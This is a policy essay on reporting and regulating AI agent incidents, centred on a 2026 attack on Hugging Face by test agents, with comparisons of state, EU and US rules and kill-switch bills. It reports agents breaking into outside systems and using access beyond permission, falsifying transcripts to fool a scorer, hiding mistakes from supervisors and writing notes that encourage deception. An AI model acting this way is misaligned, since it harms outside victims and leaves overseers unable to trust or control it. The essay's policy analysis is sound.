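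One report can't serve authorities, victims and the public, because some need it within hours and others need it to be accurate. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack a day after discovering it, and corrections to the early accounts followed on 26 August. If OpenAI had waited for an accurate account, other developers would have learned of the danger five weeks later. An early report can be incomplete, as long as it separates confirmed facts from the developer's suspicions and gives a date for the next version.

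NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing and incident response. Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notice to an authority within a fixed period. Information sharing is a continuous exchange among developers, researchers and governments, meant to prevent future incidents. Incident response means working with the people affected to contain the current incident. The slides warn against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. This is a good reason not to require a full explanation within days, but authorities can still require a short notice in that time and the explanation later.

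### What the laws require

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require AI developers to report some incidents. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) compares these laws and finds no US federal law that clearly requires a company to report an agent's escape. The EU also has a voluntary code of practice that sets out how companies can meet the EU law's requirements.

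| Rule | In force | Deadline for the first report | What triggers it | Does the Hugging Face attack qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A "critical safety incident", of which the law lists four kinds | Probably not, though one kind is arguable |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Essentially California's definition | As in California, but the law was not yet in force |
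| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | 72 hours | Essentially California's definition | As in California, but the law was not yet in force |
| EU AI Act | Since August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | A "serious incident": death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | Doubtful |
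| EU code of practice, for companies that signed it | As above | 2 days for disrupted infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The same harms, with cybersecurity breaches named | Yes, if the Act covers a model in testing |
| US voluntary practices | Published 16 October 2026 | None | A control incident or near miss | Yes |

California defines a catastrophic risk using the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Harm from such a risk is one kind of critical safety incident. Two others are unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to people being harmed, and a loss of control that causes death or injury. The Hugging Face attack did not fit any of these three categories.

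The fourth kind, which is the closest, covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception has to happen outside a test designed to bring it out, and has to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Some of the July agents falsified their transcripts, and the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception. But they wrote that they were trying to fool an automated scorer, and a lawyer could argue that a scorer is neither a control nor a monitor. Ajeya Cotra and her critics disagree about whether the attack also demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe, so the legal duty to report depends on a question experts have not settled. Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape so far has clearly met the definition.

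A shorter deadline would not have changed this. New York and Illinois give companies a fifth of the time California normally allows, but no deadline applies to an event outside the definition.

### Whether the EU's duty covers the attack

The attack killed nobody and did not disrupt critical infrastructure, so Fischer and Presta think the AI Act's definition of a serious incident arguably excludes it. The European Commission has issued guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but the guidance isn't binding. OpenAI did report the attack to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models.

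The code of practice is clearer than the Act, and OpenAI signed it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral also signed it, according to Joana Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Meta did not, so it has only the Act's vaguer wording to follow. Under the code, the reporting period starts when a company becomes aware that its model was involved. OpenAI became aware on 20 July, so its first report was due by 25 July.

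OpenAI seems to have met that deadline. On 31 July, Commission officials told reporters that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them privately before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI went public on 21 July. Anthropic had identified its first three incidents by 24 July and published them on 30 July, so it may have notified the Commission just within the five days or just after. It is unclear whether a private briefing counts as a report under the code.

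The code handles the conflict between speed and accuracy well. After the first report, a developer must send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The developer can therefore correct an early mistake without having broken any rule.

More basically, the Act may not apply to models in testing at all. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not tests under real-world conditions. It reports that legal experts therefore doubted that the Act applied here. Four members of the European Parliament, including the Act's lead negotiator, agree that there is a gap. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official answered that the rules do not apply during testing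 but do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, and gave Hugging Face as an example.

The official's reading fits the purpose of the law, since an escaped model is more dangerous than one sold with its safeguards on. It is harder to reconcile with the law's text, which puts duties on companies that place models on the market. In the Hugging Face case, most of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell, but the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public product. A court might find that the duty covered GPT-5.6 Sol but not the research model.

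### The AI Office's inquiry

The inquiry has moved slowly, and the press began calling it an investigation before the Commission did. These were the main steps in 2026:

- 2 August: the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models.
- 29 August: the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set asked leading developers about security, outside testing and monitoring. Another asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data.
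- 14 October: Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks on outside organisations.
- 6 November: the AI Office sent both companies specific questions about the incidents.
- 4 December: Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that both companies were expected to face investigative proceedings. Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026) carried the story.

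A request for information is a preliminary step. According to Mondaq, the AI Office can fine a company for a misleading answer and can evaluate the model if the answers are inadequate. By mid-October the Commission had not found that either company broke the law, and in November the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, still described investigations as something that could follow. If the December report is right, the Commission was then about to open formal proceedings, roughly four and a half months after the attack.

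The accounts also conflict on what the AI Office had asked by October. *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a post on the blog Bot Mutiny that relays the Euronews story, says the requests concerned the two companies' incidents and that the AI Office sent them because it found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. But the topics Virkkunen listed in October match the general requests of August. Diário de Notícias interviewed her in November, and its article *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* presents the questions of 6 November as the ones about the incidents. The AI Office may not have asked detailed questions about a July attack until November.

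Virkkunen explained those questions to Portuguese journalists. She said the Commission had received incident reports but lacked a complete picture, partly because the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since.

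The AI Office may also be too small for this work. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that the office has around 125 staff to cover all its duties. Brando Benifei, the Act's lead negotiator in Parliament, considers that nowhere near enough.

### The American practices and the victims

Three of the ten voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October concern reporting. As the National Law Review summarises them, a developer should:

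1. Notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those it only passed through on the way to its target, and share timelines and transcripts with their security teams.
2. Meet any legal duty to report, such as reporting a cybersecurity incident to CISA. After that, it should voluntarily tell specialist centres at NIST and the NSA about control incidents and near misses, concentrating on what the agent did without instruction and why.
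3. Tell the public where appropriate, ideally with an independent forensic audit.

For the third, the agencies' timing is "as early as feasible", according to The Vanguard USA. These practices cover far more than the state laws do, because they include near misses and have no threshold of deaths or damage. They also put victims first. A company can ignore them without penalty, but they may gain some force indirectly, since the National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct.

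The executive at the security company Mitiga who criticised the agencies' definition also objects, in TechRadar, that they wrote the document for the wrong readers. It is meant mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and none of the victims he lists was doing that when an agent reached it. Under the practices, for example, a developer should revoke the stolen credentials it controls, which leaves victims to find and cancel the rest. The practices also don't cover monitoring the accounts and access tokens that an agent uses inside someone else's system, although records of that activity are evidence that doesn't come from the agent itself.

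The practices put notifying victims first in the reporting stage, but they give victims little to do except wait for the message. The Mitiga executive advises companies to make themselves easy to contact, write notification terms into contracts with AI vendors, keep their own logs for longer and report intrusions themselves. Participants in the May workshop also wanted stronger contract terms on notification, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Contracts can help companies that buy agents, but they can't help a victim that has no relationship with the developer of the agent that attacked it.

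### OpenAI's framework and its six cases

OpenAI adopted its own reporting rules after outsiders disclosed an incident that it had not. Between 11 May and 2 July, its agents used a German wiki for software developers as a message board, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026). Four researchers attributed 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages to 3,103 agents. The agents were allowed to read the site but not to write on it, as The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* explains. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years.

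The researchers published their findings on 4 September. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode publicly and promised a reporting framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). By 7 September the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but a Commission spokesman would not say when. The date matters because a summer report would show that the private channel worked before the public knew, while a September one would suggest that OpenAI reported only after the researchers published.

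OpenAI published the framework on 16 September. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) describes it as a way for users to report misalignment, though OpenAI had promised criteria for when and how it would disclose such incidents itself. OpenAI included six cases from the previous six months, all involving models still in development. Agents had made up data, moved files onto the public internet without permission and hidden their mistakes from the people supervising them. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol summarized its earlier work and included reminders to itself that encouraged deception.

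Nobody seems to have died or lost property in these cases, so the state laws would probably not have required OpenAI to report any of them. The cases are still useful for studying how misbehaviour develops, for the same reason that the nuclear regulator collects reports of events much less serious than core damage. OpenAI also argued that decisions about how AI advances should rest on evidence that people outside the leading companies can examine. But it chose the six cases itself, so outsiders can't use them to estimate how often its models misbehave.

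### How long disclosure takes

The Medicare case shows how both detection and investigation can delay reporting. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government 84 days later, on 10 September, in an email to a general public inbox. Fischer and Presta report that the company had known for a month. So nobody at OpenAI knew about the breach for roughly the first 54 days, and the company spent the next 30 investigating. It later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

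A rule requiring OpenAI to report within 72 hours of discovery would have cut the delay from 84 days to about 57. Most of the delay would have remained because a deadline that starts at discovery doesn't make a company detect an incident sooner. It may even give a company a small incentive to look less hard for incidents.

The delay could also have destroyed the victim's evidence. The Mitiga executive notes in TechRadar that organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. An organisation with that policy would have had six days left to save its records of the first intrusion.

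Other cases took a similar time:

| Case | First known act | When it came out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | OpenAI discloses its part on 21 July | 10 days |
| An Anthropic model sends police in Philadelphia a fabricated tip | 18 July | Anthropic had not detected it before late September | 72 days |
| An OpenAI agent breaches the Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI emails the government on 10 September | 84 days |
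| OpenAI agents take over the German wiki | 11 May | Outside researchers publish on 4 September | 116 days |
| Google's Gemini breaks into three companies | May | Google confirms it on 18 September | About four months |

The Hugging Face gap is the shortest largely because the victim caught the intruders and had already published its own account.

*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Joana Soares, 2026) reports that in Google's case, Gemini found information online and guessed credentials that it treated as within the test's scope. Fischer and Presta put Google's delay at nearly two months, while the table gives four. Both figures can be right if Google learned of the break-ins in late July. Google told the public only after The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. Until a reporter asks, outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a company intends to disclose an incident eventually.

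IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports similar findings from a larger collection, a ledger kept by the AI security vendor Manifold Security. As of 30 October, it listed 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. The median time from the agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only about 14 of the 59 disclosures (24%) fully explained the root cause, and about 7 (12%) gave the exact model and version.

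Manifold benefits if companies worry about rogue agents, and its choice of incidents affects every one of these figures. The way it measures delay also limits what the median can show:

- The count starts with the agent's first action, so it combines slow detection with slow reporting. A company that reported within an hour of discovery could still have a delay of 70 days.
- Only disclosed incidents can appear. If 20 more were still secret and had already lasted longer than any in the ledger, the median would move from the 30th shortest delay to the 40th.
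- An incident from September 2026 could enter the ledger only if someone disclosed it within about two months, so the newest cases will look fast.
- Companies often disclose several old incidents after one review. Those delays are not independent, and a few big reviews could move the median a long way.

The second and third points suggest that 70 days is too low an estimate for all incidents, including those still hidden, and too high an estimate of how long companies stay silent once they know. A ledger that also listed the date of discovery would let readers check both, but companies would have to publish that date.

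### What fuller disclosure costs

Security is the most common reason for withholding information about an incident. A detailed public report may describe a flaw that other organisations have not yet repaired. Software companies already have a routine for this. Whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately, gives it time to produce a repair, and then publishes an entry in a shared catalogue. Jack Nelson, head of information security at the software company Ivanti, told IT Brew that this catalogue is an imperfect but decent model for agent incidents, and that the people using the affected software may need to hear before the public does. Security is a sensible reason to tell some people before others, but it doesn't justify not telling the victim, who has to fix the flaw.

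Early reports may also get the cause wrong, as Anthropic's did in July when it mostly blamed the test set-up. But its account of the three intrusions held up, and that was the part the affected organisations needed. A developer could avoid most of this problem by leaving the cause out of its first report, or by listing the explanations it has not yet ruled out.

Liability is harder to deal with. Fischer and Presta point out that the main US law against hacking requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and an agent acting by itself leaves no obvious person to charge. Civil claims are still possible, and a frank account of what went wrong helps whoever is suing. An article in the National Law Review advises companies to have their lawyers direct investigations where appropriate, so that they can keep the results confidential in court. This is ordinary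 legal advice, but if every developer follows it, the documents most useful to other developers may be the last to come out.

A regulator can also discourage reporting by how it treats the companies that report. OpenAI and Anthropic published the most detailed accounts of their incidents, and they are the two companies Virkkunen named as having received specific questions. She did not name Google, although she had mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind and Meta in October. The AI Office may have had good reasons for questioning those two, such as the scale of the Hugging Face attack. A lawyer at another company could still conclude that disclosing less would attract less attention from regulators. The AI Office could remove that incentive by sending the same questions to every developer whose agents have reached an outside party.

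### How aviation handles near misses

Airlines faced this problem in 1974. On 1 December a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood what their clearance to approach the airport allowed. Weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

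The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the body that could punish them. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, took over collecting the reports. Its analysts remove identifying details before sharing anything. The FAA agreed not to use the reports against the people who file them, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If a pilot breaks a rule by mistake and files a report within ten days, the FAA normally waives the penalty. Accidents must be reported to investigators immediately through a separate channel.

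The system is valuable because people describe dangers that nobody else would have known about. It doesn't measure how often things go wrong, because reporting is voluntary.

The American practices of October already contain part of this design, since NIST, like NASA, collects information without regulating the companies that provide it. But a voluntary document can't stop a state prosecutor or the FTC from using what a developer discloses, so a company's lawyers have little reason to approve a frank report. Legislators would have to protect those disclosures. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes a confidential EU channel through which technology workers can alert the authorities to illegal conduct. But a near miss often isn't illegal, so an engineer who notices one may have nothing to report there.

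Some of aviation's advantages would not apply to AI. Hundreds of thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, so a report without names is hard to trace. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and an anonymous account of 1,200 agents sharing a message board would have identified OpenAI immediately. Pilots also have a stronger reason to report, because they may die in the accident that a report could prevent. An AI company can lose customers by reporting and suffer little if the harm falls on outsiders.

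Confidentiality suits near misses that stay inside a developer's own systems, such as an agent that finds a way out of its test environment and doesn't use it. Companies can keep these events secret most easily, and the state laws do not cover them. Once an agent has entered someone else's system, secrecy puts the developer's interests ahead of the victim's. A reporting law could protect developers that promptly report internal near misses, and require all developers to tell any outside victim within days of discovering an intrusion, whether or not anyone was hurt.

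## How governments and the public respond

Legislators seldom take up a technical danger until an event forces them to. Thomas Birkland, an American political scientist, studied which events do this. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) defines a "focusing event" as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm. The public and policymakers must also learn of it at about the same time, so that officials can't deal with it quietly first.

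Birkland found that such an event gets a problem onto the agenda, but the result depends heavily on who has already organised around it. Scientists and engineers had long worked together on earthquakes, so congressional hearings after an earthquake tended to cover research and safer buildings. No comparable group worked on hurricanes, and hearings after them dealt mostly with relief. Groups had organised on both sides of the oil spill issue, and Congress had argued about liability for spills for over a decade when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later, drawing largely on existing proposals.

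If the theory holds for AI, a warning shot can draw attention to a neglected proposal and weaken the people blocking it. But it can't create the proposal, or a group that will still be pressing for it a year later. It also doesn't determine which problem people think they have seen. When the Soviet satellite Sputnik alarmed Americans in 1957, they responded by speeding up, and within a year Congress was spending heavily on science education.

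The Hugging Face attack was a fairly weak focusing event. It was sudden and suggested that worse could follow, but nobody died. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered its public models or datasets, so most of its users had nothing to notice.

### What people expected beforehand

Before July 2026, people who thought about warning shots had broadly four expectations:

- A shock would open the way to regulation that had been politically impossible.
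- Society would barely respond, because each incident would look only slightly worse than the one before.
- Society would respond badly, with measures that were token or harmful.
- Governments would treat the event as a cybersecurity problem and overlook the loss of control.

If Anyone Builds It made the pessimistic case in August 2025. It called the reaction to earlier warning signs a collective shrug and expected a larger shock to produce a minimal, unserious or counterproductive response. Its main example was COVID-19. Researchers still disagree about whether the pandemic began with a laboratory leak, but one might have expected the possibility alone to end experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Instead, the experiments continued largely unrestricted, and the subject became more politicised.

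The same essay also argued that a disaster caused by a fairly weak AI would probably not lead to action against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, for example, companies could say that the remedy was better AI for defence. However, politicians who were already worried about superintelligence could use a minor AI disaster as a reason to act against it. The essay compared this to the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to. This is close to Birkland's view that preparation largely determines the response.

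Many advocates made a more practical version of the same point. They expected a real incident to be confusing at first. The news would carry several explanations, and most people would lose interest before investigators found the cause. The early accounts of the July attack closely matched this expectation. Advocates therefore thought the public would need some idea of the danger beforehand.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

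Two members of the House of Representatives, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion. The headline is wrong about when they introduced the bill, but the draft is a clear example of a proposal that was ready before an incident became public. They would probably have introduced it anyway, but the attack gave people a reason to pay attention.

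The draft, *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Such a company would have to keep the ability to stop the system running, cut off users and shut it down. It would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security, which could then order it to act. A covered incident is any of these, if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing":

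- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage.
- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the draft calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The exclusion for tests is a serious flaw, because the July attack began in a test. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concluded that an identical event would apparently not trigger the emergency power. The department could reply that the draft defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", and that the agents had left that environment. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the draft doesn't define.

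A second obstacle is that the bill applies only to technology the company sells. Most of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The sponsors could fix both problems by covering unreleased models and ending the exclusion once a system affects computers outside the test. A European Commission official has already interpreted the EU's rules in roughly that way.

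But the definition is very broad for systems already on the market. A customer's agent that hid a trivial mistake from a monitor could count as a covered incident, while 700 agents attacking a company from inside a test might not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted by Gruetzemacher, uses "loss of control" only for systems outside anyone's control when regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. The July attack falls well short of that. Officials using these two definitions of the phrase could disagree about nearly every incident.

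The emergency power also becomes available later than the sponsors' summary suggests. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over any system that "can cause catastrophic harm". Under the draft bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a covered incident "has occurred", so a near miss would not trigger the power.

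A company has to obey the Secretary's order even while appealing it. It has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and if the department doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can then go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day, nearly 15 times the daily revenue of a company that takes in $500 million a year. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and its operating records, which would greatly help investigators.

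A kill switch would not have stopped the July attack sooner, because Hugging Face had shut the agents out before OpenAI knew whose they were. The more important failure was in detection, but the bill treats the incident as a failure of the kill switch.

### Progress in Congress

By the start of December, Congress had not passed any of the bills. In mid-September, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported several proposals but no timetable for a vote. The House was about to recess until after the November elections. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation, and President Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax".

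On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy tried to speed up a separate kill-switch bill by asking the Senate to advance it without objection. Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, blocked it by objecting. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul feared an open-ended mandate and asked whether doctors would have to build kill switches into software that analyses prescriptions. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy refused because another study would cause more delay.

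Paul's objection is weaker against Lieu and Moran's bill, because the bill's cost and revenue thresholds would exclude nearly all medical software. A hospital could still suffer if the government shut down a model that its software relied on. Under the draft, the department would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure. The draft also mentions moving users to a backup or an earlier version.

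The FRONTIER Act, a bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would have the Commerce Department license outside organisations to assess developers. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The text introduced in July, *The Frontier Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), lists loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident, without California's condition that it cause death or injury.

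Obernolte and Trahan now disagree about how far their bill should override state laws. The original July version, though prompted partly by AI incidents, would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan published an outline that would override only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

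These are the main American proposals, along with two other responses:

| Response | The problem it addresses | Does it bind anyone? | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Nobody can make a company stop a dangerous system | Large developers, if it passes | In the House Homeland Security Committee in late November |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy) | People might lose the ability to shut a system down | Developers, if it passes, but they would control the switch | Blocked on 16 September |
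| FRONTIER Act | Outsiders don't check how developers handle risk | Developers, if it passes | Trahan was rewriting it in November |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Organisations can't track or control agents | It would have NIST write guidelines | Announced on 9 September |
| Ban on superintelligence (Sanders and Casar) | Companies are trying to build systems that could dominate people | All developers, if it passes | Announced on 3 September |
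| AI Safety and Innovation Caucus | Congress lacks quick advice after an incident | No | Formed in November |
| White House accord | Companies need stronger internal controls | No | Signed on 29 September |

The caucus could matter despite its lack of power. Lau and colleagues report that it has more than two dozen House members from both parties, who intend to act as a rapid-response body when AI systems malfunction. They would use contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to work out the cause and advise Congress. This gives the House something like the organised community that Birkland found around earthquakes. But the members would rely on their contacts for the facts, and METR's investigators needed three visits to OpenAI to establish facts of this kind.

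The Leadership Now Project, an association of business leaders, has called for mandatory incident reporting, liability rules, and a government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

The November elections gave the Democrats control of Congress. From January, they will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and Lieu will hold the party's fourth-highest position in the House. He wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before then. If it doesn't, the sponsors will have to introduce the bill again. Trump will still be president and could veto any bill Congress passes.

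### Responses outside Congress

The accord of 29 September came much faster than any law, partly because it was less demanding. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), it covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. So each company can decide what to do if an auditor's findings are expensive to act on.

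Other responses differ mostly in whom they can bind. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and a court could order the company to change its conduct, but a ruling would not directly bind its competitors. Australia's parliamentary inquiry can recommend new rules but cannot impose them. Banks that have tightened limits on their own agents can enforce those limits immediately, though the limits don't apply to agents that others run. The EU's AI Office already has legal powers over developers, but its inquiry was still at an early stage.

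The US government has also shown that it can restrict models without a new law. Tom's Hardware reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't verify its customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers regained access the next day. Lieu and Moran's announcement called this a shutdown under export law. The order had much the same effect, but it barred only foreign nationals.

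The episode weakens the argument that the government has no way to stop a model. It also shows why a power designed for that purpose might be better. Export controls restrict who may use a technology, but a model that misbehaves may do so no matter who is using it. Export controls would also have been little use against the July agents, which OpenAI was running itself.

### How the predictions have fared

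Politicians responded to the incident, contrary to the prediction that society would be indifferent. They introduced or announced at least five bills in two months, though some of the proposals were older than the incident. In September, the heads of AI companies added to the pressure by calling for a slowdown. *If Anyone Builds It* predicted that each successive incident would attract less attention, and that could still happen. The response to another attack of about the same size next summer would be a better test of that prediction.

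It is too early to reject the hope that a shock would lead to regulation. Four months after the Exxon Valdez spill, Congress was still more than a year from passing a law. But the spill had visible victims and angered a coastal industry, while the main victim in July was a technology company. By Birkland's account, organised groups now have to keep attention on the subject until the new Congress can vote. A caucus and a few coalitions may or may not be enough to do that.

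The fear that governments would see only a hacking problem was only partly right. Both main House bills name loss of control, and Sanders and Casar want to ban superintelligence altogether. But the Kill Switch Act excludes testing, which is where the loss of control happened. The exclusion seems unintentional. The drafters evidently had products in mind before the incident and did not revise the definition afterwards. Having a proposal ready saves time, but it may address the danger its sponsors imagined better than the one that occurred.

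### What the polls can show

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites a November exit poll in which 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. This is probably the NBC exit poll for which Lau and colleagues report a figure of more than half. Voters also approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres.

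That result is weak evidence of how the public reacted to the Hugging Face attack. The question combined two subjects, and someone angry about electricity prices or a construction project could answer yes without having heard of a rogue agent. The ballot measures suggest that many voters had such concerns. The poll also covered only people who voted, and it was conducted once, in November, so it can't show whether opinion had changed since June.

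To measure the effect, a pollster would have to ask similar samples the same question shortly before the disclosure, shortly after it, and again some months later. Small shifts would still be hard to detect. If about half of the 1,000 people in each of two polls say yes, the difference between the polls has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points, so a rise from 50% to 53% could easily be chance. A lasting change would be even harder to attribute to one event, because an Anthropic researcher resigned in September, warning that AI could kill everyone within a decade, and the head of Anthropic called for a slower pace that month. In late October, a scandal over the head of Nvidia and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset put AI companies back in the news.

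Suspicion of the companies' motives is also hard to separate from views about the danger. In July, some experts thought OpenAI benefited from a story about powerful models. Trump voiced a different suspicion in September, when he asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would ruin them. Someone who shares either view might dismiss the warning but still want to regulate the companies because they don't trust them. A poll that asks only whether people are "concerned about AI" would count that person the same way as someone who fully believes OpenAI's report. A better poll would describe the attack to one random group in the developer's words and to another in the victim's, then ask both groups what the government should do.

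### What preparedness research finds missing

An official with the legal power to act still needs people who can carry out the decision. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) examines what a government would need to be able to do in an AI crisis. It argues that governments usually rank risks by likelihood and prepare for the worst of the likely ones, which works badly when nobody can estimate the likelihood. For example, an influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not anticipate a virus that people could spread without symptoms.

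Their alternative is to collect very different scenarios and look for abilities that would help in many of them. The August paper, from a research programme run by the organisation Arcadia Impact, does this in three steps:

1. Build a library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks using AI and cyberattacks using AI. Within each class, the team chose three yes-or-no features and looked for a scenario with each combination. For loss of control, one feature was whether AI systems had begun improving themselves.
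2. List what a government might need to do, as pairs of an action and a target, such as "contain" and "deployment". This produced 65 capabilities. For each scenario, raters decide whether the capability is relevant, whether officials could improvise it in time and whether anything could replace it. They then score how well it would work and how much harm it would do.
3. Choose priorities with an explicit rule. One rule favours capabilities that help in most scenarios and rarely backfire. Another counts only those that would stop a crisis.

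The choice of scenarios can bias the exercise. Twelve of the 15 scenarios in an earlier US planning system involved terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities was also skewed toward it. Setting the features in advance lets readers see that bias but doesn't remove it.

In the pilot, loss of control was the hardest class to improvise for. In 62% of the capability-scenario pairs in that class, the government needed a capability it could not put together in time, compared with 36% for cyberattacks, where existing institutions could do more. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities the team rated, with no substitute for any of them. If a government had a 90% chance of having each one ready, and the chances were independent, it would have about a 28% chance of having all 12 ready.

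Coordination between institutions ranked near the top under most rules. It helped in nearly every kind of crisis but was decisive in only 4% of scenarios, while cutting off an AI system's deployment was decisive in 32%. A government therefore needs both, and starting with coordination probably takes fewer resources. The team recommends naming a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance and checking which relationships with developers, cloud companies and allies already work.

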